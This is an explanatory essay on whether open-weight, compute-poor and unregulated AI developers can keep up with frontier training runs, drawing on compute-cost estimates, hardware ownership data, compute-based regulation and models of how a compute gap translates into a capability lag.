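# Whether open or unregulated AI development can keep pace with the frontier of large-scale training

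## What frontier training costs and who works outside it

Developers train large AI models by using specialised chips to process huge quantities of text, images and other data and adjust the billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine how the model behaves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a leading training run now costs so much that only a few companies can afford one.

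The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The "released frontier" is the set of most capable models that customers can use, which may be weaker because companies sometimes hold back their strongest work. Many developers work outside the small group that sets the frontier. Some publish their models for anyone to download, some sell AI services with a fraction of the leaders' hardware, some pool machines over the internet, and some might one day train in defiance of a ban. Whether any of them can keep pace matters to governments as much as to investors. If only five or six companies can build the strongest models, a regulator can focus on supervising those companies. But supervising them would delay the arrival of equally strong models elsewhere by only months if a laboratory with a tenth of their hardware could catch up in that time.

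### From chips to dollars

Most public numbers on the subject come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates what developers do not disclose. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by dividing their theoretical 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s on this measure.

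To turn a FLOP count into a price, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, first work out how many hours of chip time the run needs and then multiply by the rental price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

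In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives about 470 million chip-hours and a cost of about $940 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take six and a half months to complete the run. Across the full range of assumptions that Denain and Wu allow, the same run costs between $600 million and $2.8 billion.

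Those are rental prices, and a company that owns its chips pays less. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) priced frontier runs both ways and found that renting costs about twice as much as owning, when the owner's costs include only energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run. For an owner, a run like Grok 4's therefore costs roughly half a billion dollars.

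### How fast compute and cost have grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold over the period. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Better chips account for roughly all of the difference, since performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over 5.

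An older estimate was lower. Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared, and Epoch AI summarises their result as cost growth of 2.4 times a year. The trend since then is less clear than the newer figure of 3.5 suggests. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, in constant dollars. It finds a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is only about a doubling each year.

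Missing data may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because their developers disclosed too little. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores instead, its estimates are rough. In its own test of the method, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the fivefold trend had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of September 2026 would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than six times as much as Grok 4. The public record does not show whether growth slowed or such runs took place and outsiders could not measure them, so Grok 4's figure is best treated as a minimum for the largest run.

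Developers have scaled up training partly by running it for longer, but that source of growth is running out. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs grew by about 1.4 times a year, which accounted for around a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs longer than roughly nine months aren't worthwhile, because a team that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake one that started earlier. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will need more or better chips to increase compute, which mostly means spending more money.

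The same analysis estimates algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability as methods and data improve. Its central estimate is a factor of three a year, with a range from two to six. A fixed level of capability therefore gets cheaper quickly even as the frontier gets more expensive, and much of the disagreement about outsiders is over which trend matters more.

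### The final run and the research behind it

Each cost given so far is for a single final run, the one that produces the model a company releases, and leaves out the computing power used for other research and development. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The final run of GPT-4.5 therefore cost at most about $500 million, a tenth of that year's total.

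The other $4.5 billion went mostly to compute for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Not all of it was spent on GPT-4.5, so the model has no single correct price. But a newcomer who budgeted only for the final run could pay for the compute and still not know how to train the model. The $5.6 million that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in late 2024 also covers only the final run.

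In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers spend so much on preparation because they want to be sure the method is right before they commit to a long and costly training run. Grok 4 may be an example of scaling up too early. According to Transformer, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked other laboratories' improvements in method.

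Small companies show the same pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. They had expected higher shares at followers, which can skip experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed through publications, rumour or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Only MiniMax fits that expectation, and its share falls to about 12 per cent without its video model Hailuo, although that adjustment understates the true figure somewhat. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle whether followers spend a higher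 share on final runs. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably take a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

### Who has the hardware

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Using the whole site, the company could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, costs an estimated $38 billion before it opens. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

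Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates of how much computing power the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. (Inference is the running of finished models for customers.)

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
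| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A compute-poor laboratory is one with roughly a tenth or less of the leaders' computing power, which at the end of 2025 meant fewer than about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold is rising quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

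OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

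The owners' capital spending is rising quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses company accounts to put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on the year before. Their guidance for the full year totals between $720 billion and $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for both. In July, analysts' forecasts for the four companies' combined spending in 2027 averaged nearly $950 billion (Fortune, 2026).

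Only part of these sums goes to training. The capacity they pay for mostly serves customers, and some of the money goes to things unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Even OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. The spending still matters for training because a company can move chips from serving customers to training, while an outsider without customers has no such chips to move.

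### Rules that depend on training compute

Two laws impose extra duties on developers based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

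California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

Neither law forbids a large training run, and neither threshold is high any more. By the formula above, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million in rented chips, and reaching the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. Epoch AI had already identified 33 models over the European threshold by about mid-2025. The first model over the Californian threshold was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start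 of 2030. The thresholds once covered only frontier developers, but they are coming to cover a growing number of companies well behind the frontier.

### Four kinds of outsider

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, whatever the licence and however rich the developer. A closed model's parameters stay with the developer, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. In debates about outsiders, people often conflate "open", "poorly funded" and "unregulated". Sorting developers by their resources and legal position keeps the three separate.

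Well-funded publishers of open weights have, or could buy, the hardware for a frontier training run, and they choose to give away the resulting model. Meta is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that it trained Llama 3.1-405B, released for download in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Nvidia, which sells most of the industry its chips, published Nemotron-4 340B, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These companies count as outsiders only because they have released model weights, while the strongest models are usually closed, and they could stop doing so if their strategy changed.

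Compute-poor commercial laboratories such as MiniMax and Z.ai sell AI services and raise money from investors, but their research compute costs 3 or 4 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Many of them publish their weights, a business decision they can make separately for each model. MiniMax, for example, has released the weights of its language model M2 but offers its video model Hailuo 02 only through a paid service.

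Volunteer and pooled networks rely on decentralised training, in which computers with many owners in many places train one model together over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect coordinated such a run across several continents and produced INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters. These projects operate within the law and usually publish everything, but they lack a large cluster of their own.

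Projects that would operate illegally are mostly hypothetical for now, since current rules impose duties on large training runs but do not ban them. Such a project might be run by a criminal group, a company hiding its work, or a government-backed programme, so it could be well funded, and it would have good reasons not to publish its weights. It would depend on a parallel market, meaning trade or production outside legally permitted or supervised channels. The closest existing example is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, of more than 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024. In that case, American export law forbids the sale of the chips, but the training itself may be legal where it happens.

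Publishing a model openly does not put its developer outside the law either. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, and Llama 3.1-405B is at almost four times the training-compute threshold for that category. Mistral, a French company with far less hardware than the leaders, published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that restricts commercial use. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that training the model took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is right, Mistral Large 2 is also subject to the stricter European duties.

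### Leading, influencing and trailing

"Keeping pace" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The usual measure is lag, the time between when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open or outside model reached it. For the score, researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024.

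An outsider leads if its model reaches a new level of general capability before any from the leading companies, so that the lag is zero or negative. Winning on one benchmark would not be enough, nor would matching the best released models while the large companies have stronger unreleased ones.

An outsider influences from behind if it changes what the leaders do without ever getting ahead of them. It might force them to cut prices, supply a method they adopt, or make them release a model earlier than planned. Proof of influence requires a change in the leaders' conduct and some reason to think the outsider caused it, not just a short lag.

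An outsider is merely trailing when it reproduces what the leaders did some time ago without changing what they do next. Trailing can still matter a great deal to everyone else, because a capability that is dangerous in the wrong hands is just as dangerous when it arrives late. The delay may also be short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the best open models in the first part of 2026.

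The outcome may well differ between kinds of outsiders. Meta has the hardware to lead and could publish the weights of any model it trains, while a volunteer network that publishes everything still has to obtain the chips.

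## The case that capital keeps outsiders behind

Training compute matters so much to capability that the simplest forecast is that developers with little of it will stay behind. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, examines that forecast for a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Such a laboratory can't outspend its rivals, so to catch up it would have to get about ten times as much out of each chip. Ho concludes that it probably can't, though he says his evidence is limited.

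For some companies the gap is wider than tenfold. Epoch AI estimates from second-hand reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) together spent less than a tenth of that over roughly a year. MiniMax spent about one twenty-ninth as much as Anthropic, and Z.ai about one nineteenth.

### A saving has to favour the outsider

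Ho argues that a more efficient method helps a compute-poor laboratory catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps the leaders. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model. If every developer adopts it, they can all do twice as much with the same hardware, but a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' chips can still do only a tenth of what they do.

An outsider might narrow the gap with the leaders by inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or distilling their models. Only invention could put it ahead, because copying and distillation depend on what others have already achieved. But both could still help it take the lead, since a laboratory that has nearly caught up needs a smaller invention to get ahead. Ho thinks distillation helps outsiders most, shrinking the gap by a factor of several but probably less than ten.

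### Inventing better methods

Laboratories with little compute can still invent important methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that needs less compute. But Ho thinks the leaders are more likely to find the next big efficiency gain, partly because finding one takes so much compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers test methods at several scales. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

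Some methods also improve efficiency more for developers with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. It found the Transformer 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, as Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

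*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses such experiments and earlier estimates to account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. Methods whose benefits grow with scale make up close to 90 per cent of that gain, measured logarithmically. They multiplied efficiency by nearly 2,900, and everything else multiplied it by between two and three. Most of the innovations that the team tested itself gave small savings that did not change with scale, as MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains.

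The two Transformer measurements imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method behaved the same way, a laboratory with ten times the compute of a rival would gain 2.6 times as much from adopting it. The tenfold gap between them would become 26-fold, measured by how much compute the old method would have needed. But this is a guess about future methods, based on tiny experiments. The largest used about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. They also left out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects explain much of the recent progress and which may depend less on scale.

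Money also helps labs attract researchers. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjustment for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Ho thinks pay is part of the reason.

The historical record fits his view. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models. Ho concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute. If so, the companies may have succeeded more because of the researchers they could hire than because of their chips, but capital would still be their underlying advantage.

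### Copying the leaders' methods

An outsider does not need to invent anything if it can find out what the leaders did. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and a competent team can reconstruct a good deal from public information. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible, because a laboratory will then commit people and chips to a project that had looked too risky.

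AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of Ho's examples. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Ho's estimates suggest that the team used about half of DeepMind's training compute, so the case provides little evidence about whether copying can overcome a tenfold gap.

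Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are harder to reconcile with his view. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. If both figures are right, DeepSeek overcame a tenfold difference in training compute, at least for a time and on some tasks. But the delay was probably longer than the release dates suggest, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

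Ho doubts that copying can close the gap in general. Even if outsiders understood a new model completely on the day of its release, they would still have to train their own, which might take about three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, outsiders also have to work out which of the rumoured methods matter. Economists have found that firms benefit modestly from their competitors' research. In one study that Ho cites, a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 or 3 per cent. He grants that market value and compute efficiency are not directly comparable.

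He also points to the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. If copying could replace experiments, these companies should spend most of their research compute on final training runs, yet Denain and Wu put the share at under a quarter for both. But outside their final runs, Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million, against OpenAI's $4.5 billion in 2024. Finding a working method on that budget would be hard if they learned nothing from other laboratories. Copying probably saves them a great deal of experimentation without removing the need for it.

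The strongest reason for doubt is that leaders can also copy outsiders. They read the academic literature and can study any model whose developer publishes its weights and methods. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many more people have moved from universities with little compute to companies with a lot of it. Several of the leading laboratories are also close to each other in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Ho suspects that ideas spread more easily among them than to developers elsewhere.

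### From a compute gap to a time lag

Ho's argument is about a ratio of compute, while most measurements of how far outsiders lag are in months. A short calculation converts the ratio to months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a developer can raise it with more chips or better techniques. Let g be the factor by which the leaders' effective compute grows each year, G the ratio of the leaders' training compute to the outsider's, and a the ratio of the outsider's efficiency to the leaders'.

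The outsider's effective compute is then a/G of the leaders' current level. The leaders passed that level when their own effective compute was a/G of what it is now. If that was L years ago, then g^L = G/a, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

lag in years = ln(G ÷ a) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose the compute gap is tenfold (G = 10) and Epoch AI's two growth estimates hold, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for methods, so g = 5 × 3 = 15. An outsider as efficient as the leaders (a = 1) is then about 10 months behind. One that gets three times as much from its compute (a = 3), roughly the kind of gain Ho attributes to distillation, is about 5 months behind. To remove the lag, the outsider would have to be ten times as efficient as the leaders.

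The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that G, a and g stay constant, and that the outsider's methods improve as quickly as the leaders'. It also treats Ho's tenfold gap in total compute as a gap between training runs. The value of g is especially uncertain. Ho's best guess for progress in methods and data is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. In the other direction, if spending on the largest runs only doubles each year, as Poleg's chart suggests, cheaper chips would bring the growth in their compute to about threefold a year.

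| Yearly growth of the leaders' effective compute | Lag at a = 1 | Lag at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9× (compute 3×, methods 3×) | 13 months | 7 months |
| 15× (compute 5×, methods 3×) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 50× (compute 5×, methods 10×) | 7 months | 4 months |

The lag is shorter when the frontier moves faster, because the leaders passed the outsider's current level more recently. But the outsider's disadvantage in effective compute is the same in every row.

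The logarithm also limits how far behind capital can keep outsiders. Under these assumptions, with g = 15, each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months to the lag, so even a hundredfold gap would keep outsiders only about 20 months behind.

According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The formula gives 12 months for the same compute gap. This agreement is only weak support for the formula, because the institute also used Epoch AI's data, in its case the Capabilities Index.

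### Why the gap might widen

The argument so far treats the compute gap as fixed. In April 2026 Ho guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had also stayed roughly constant. He thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and saw reasons it might grow.

One reason outsiders stay behind is the leaders' spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If those rates persist, the two companies will take a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's construction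 plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though leading laboratories are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. By contrast, China's six leading AI firms have about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

For Chinese laboratories, money is only part of the problem. Heffernan cites projections of $764 billion in capital spending by the large American cloud companies in 2026 and $102 billion by their Chinese counterparts, with nearly equal growth rates. American export law also prevents the Chinese companies from buying the best chips at any price. Mistral and other compute-poor laboratories in Europe do not face that restriction.

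ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and put the national total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* worked from the computing that the chips have to do and reached the same total, but only by assuming that a fifth of them are busy at any moment. If the share were 10 or 30 per cent, the total would be 5.6 or 1.9 million. The same analysis roughly estimates that all of China's model training needs a dedicated pool of only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that little of the national total goes to training new models.

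Chinese chip production will not fill the gap quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Manufacturing is another weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, were usable, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC.

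Renting chips abroad had eased the shortage, but the United States moved to restrict it in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that data centres will need an American licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly as a result. Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed, because they make no profit and need to keep producing new models to attract investors.

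Hindustan Times estimates that Chinese models lagged by around six months before the new rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months. By the formula above, doubling the compute gap would add those three months. A doubling is plausible for companies that lose much of their rented capacity while the leaders keep building.

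Chinese developers have some ways to adapt. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a one-gigawatt site, far more than the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for Huawei's data centre in the same region. Importing chips could also help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington has approved H200 sales, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports to encourage the use of domestic chips.

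### AI systems that speed up research

The gap in capability could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Leading laboratories can run more copies of the best models than anyone else and use them to write code, run experiments and improve the next model. Ho thought in April 2026 that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding-agent services that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, though use of these tools can increase without speeding up progress.

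Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is one company's assessment of itself, and it does not rule out a smaller acceleration. But it suggests that AI-assisted research had not yet separated the leaders from everyone else.

Suppose the leaders' progress in methods doubled in pace, from threefold to ninefold a year, while outsiders continued at the old rate. An outsider 10 months behind would stay 10 months behind for the first 10 months, because it would still be retracing progress the leaders made before they sped up. After that, the lag would grow by about three and a half months a year. A stable lag is therefore poor evidence that the leaders haven't pulled away, because the lag would start to grow only 10 months after they sped up.

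Ho's test also applies here. Outsiders can buy access to released models and use them in their own research, so the acceleration favours the leaders only to the extent that they keep stronger models to themselves or can afford to run many more copies. The leaders have far more chips, so they could probably do both.

### Frugality and breakthroughs

A shortage of capital may push outsiders to find more efficient methods. A leader planning a billion-dollar run has good reason to stay with a method it trusts, but a smaller laboratory may be unable to compete without taking a risk. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looks like a result of that pressure. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token it processes, which greatly reduces the computation needed to train it. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that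 the main stage of training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier.

That comparison probably overstates Moonshot's efficiency. The company has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham borrowed a figure from another Chinese model. Ho also considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, although analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) say this is not the only explanation for their progress. Even so, a twentyfold difference is large enough that careful design probably accounts for some of it.

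A method that saves compute can also help outsiders without moving them closer to the leaders. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some innovations improve even very small models, and infers that progress could continue under hardware controls. But the leaders can also use a method that works at every scale, and if they do, the ratio between the two sides stays the same.

A technique helps outsiders more than leaders if it compensates for a handicap only outsiders have. The delivery company Meituan says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and it designed the model around their limited memory. The leaders have better chips and so have less use for such a design. But the design mostly recovers performance that better chips would have provided. Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible but places LongCat well below the leading models.

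The most serious objection is that a breakthrough could upset the ranking of laboratories. When a new method appears, nobody has yet spent much compute on it, and the first gains may be within a small laboratory's compute budget. Followers narrowed the gap quickly after reasoning models appeared. Ho accepts that another such breakthrough could let a compute-poor laboratory compete at the frontier.

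The precedent only partly encourages outsiders, because OpenAI made the breakthrough and they gained by following it. To lead, a laboratory with little compute would have to make the discovery itself and then keep the leaders from applying it with ten times the compute. Secrecy might delay them, but a laboratory that publishes its methods along with its weights gives up that advantage. An open developer would therefore find it harder to keep a lead than a closed one with the same hardware.

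## The case that falling costs keep outsiders close

A laboratory with little compute can't match what the leaders do this year, but repeating their earlier work costs less every year because chips perform more operations per dollar and algorithms keep getting more efficient. People who expect outsiders to stay close argue that these savings multiply, so that even a very large difference in budgets becomes a delay of a year or two.

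Image recognition is a clear example of falling training costs because the target stayed fixed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify images in the standard ImageNet test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years accounts for a factor of 4, and methods that halve the required compute every nine months account for a factor of 40. Together they imply a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

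### Cheaper chips

The price-performance of graphics chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. That is 41 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. At the newer rate, with no change in methods, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $67 million in a year and $30 million in three years.

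Chipmakers raised price-performance by up to another factor of ten in a single step when they added support for lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits. They can't repeat that step many times, because each number has only so many bits to remove.

Outsiders may not get the full saving from better hardware. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and in a shortage sellers have little reason to cut prices. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect those companies' internal teams to pay less and get them earlier than outside customers.

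### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency matters much more than hardware, but researchers disagree about how fast it is improving. Their central estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the lowest of these estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A later recalculation gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 times for the yearly reduction. The analysis assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is false, and that progress could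 be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related the score to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Meta used the same methods and data throughout each generation of Llama, so k was estimated by comparing small and large models within each of three generations. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

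Only twelve Llama models determine k, and small changes in k have a large effect. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate concerns how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. It comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level he studied, he fitted a line through the models that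 had reached it with less compute than any before them. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 57-fold a year in a weighted average of all the levels.

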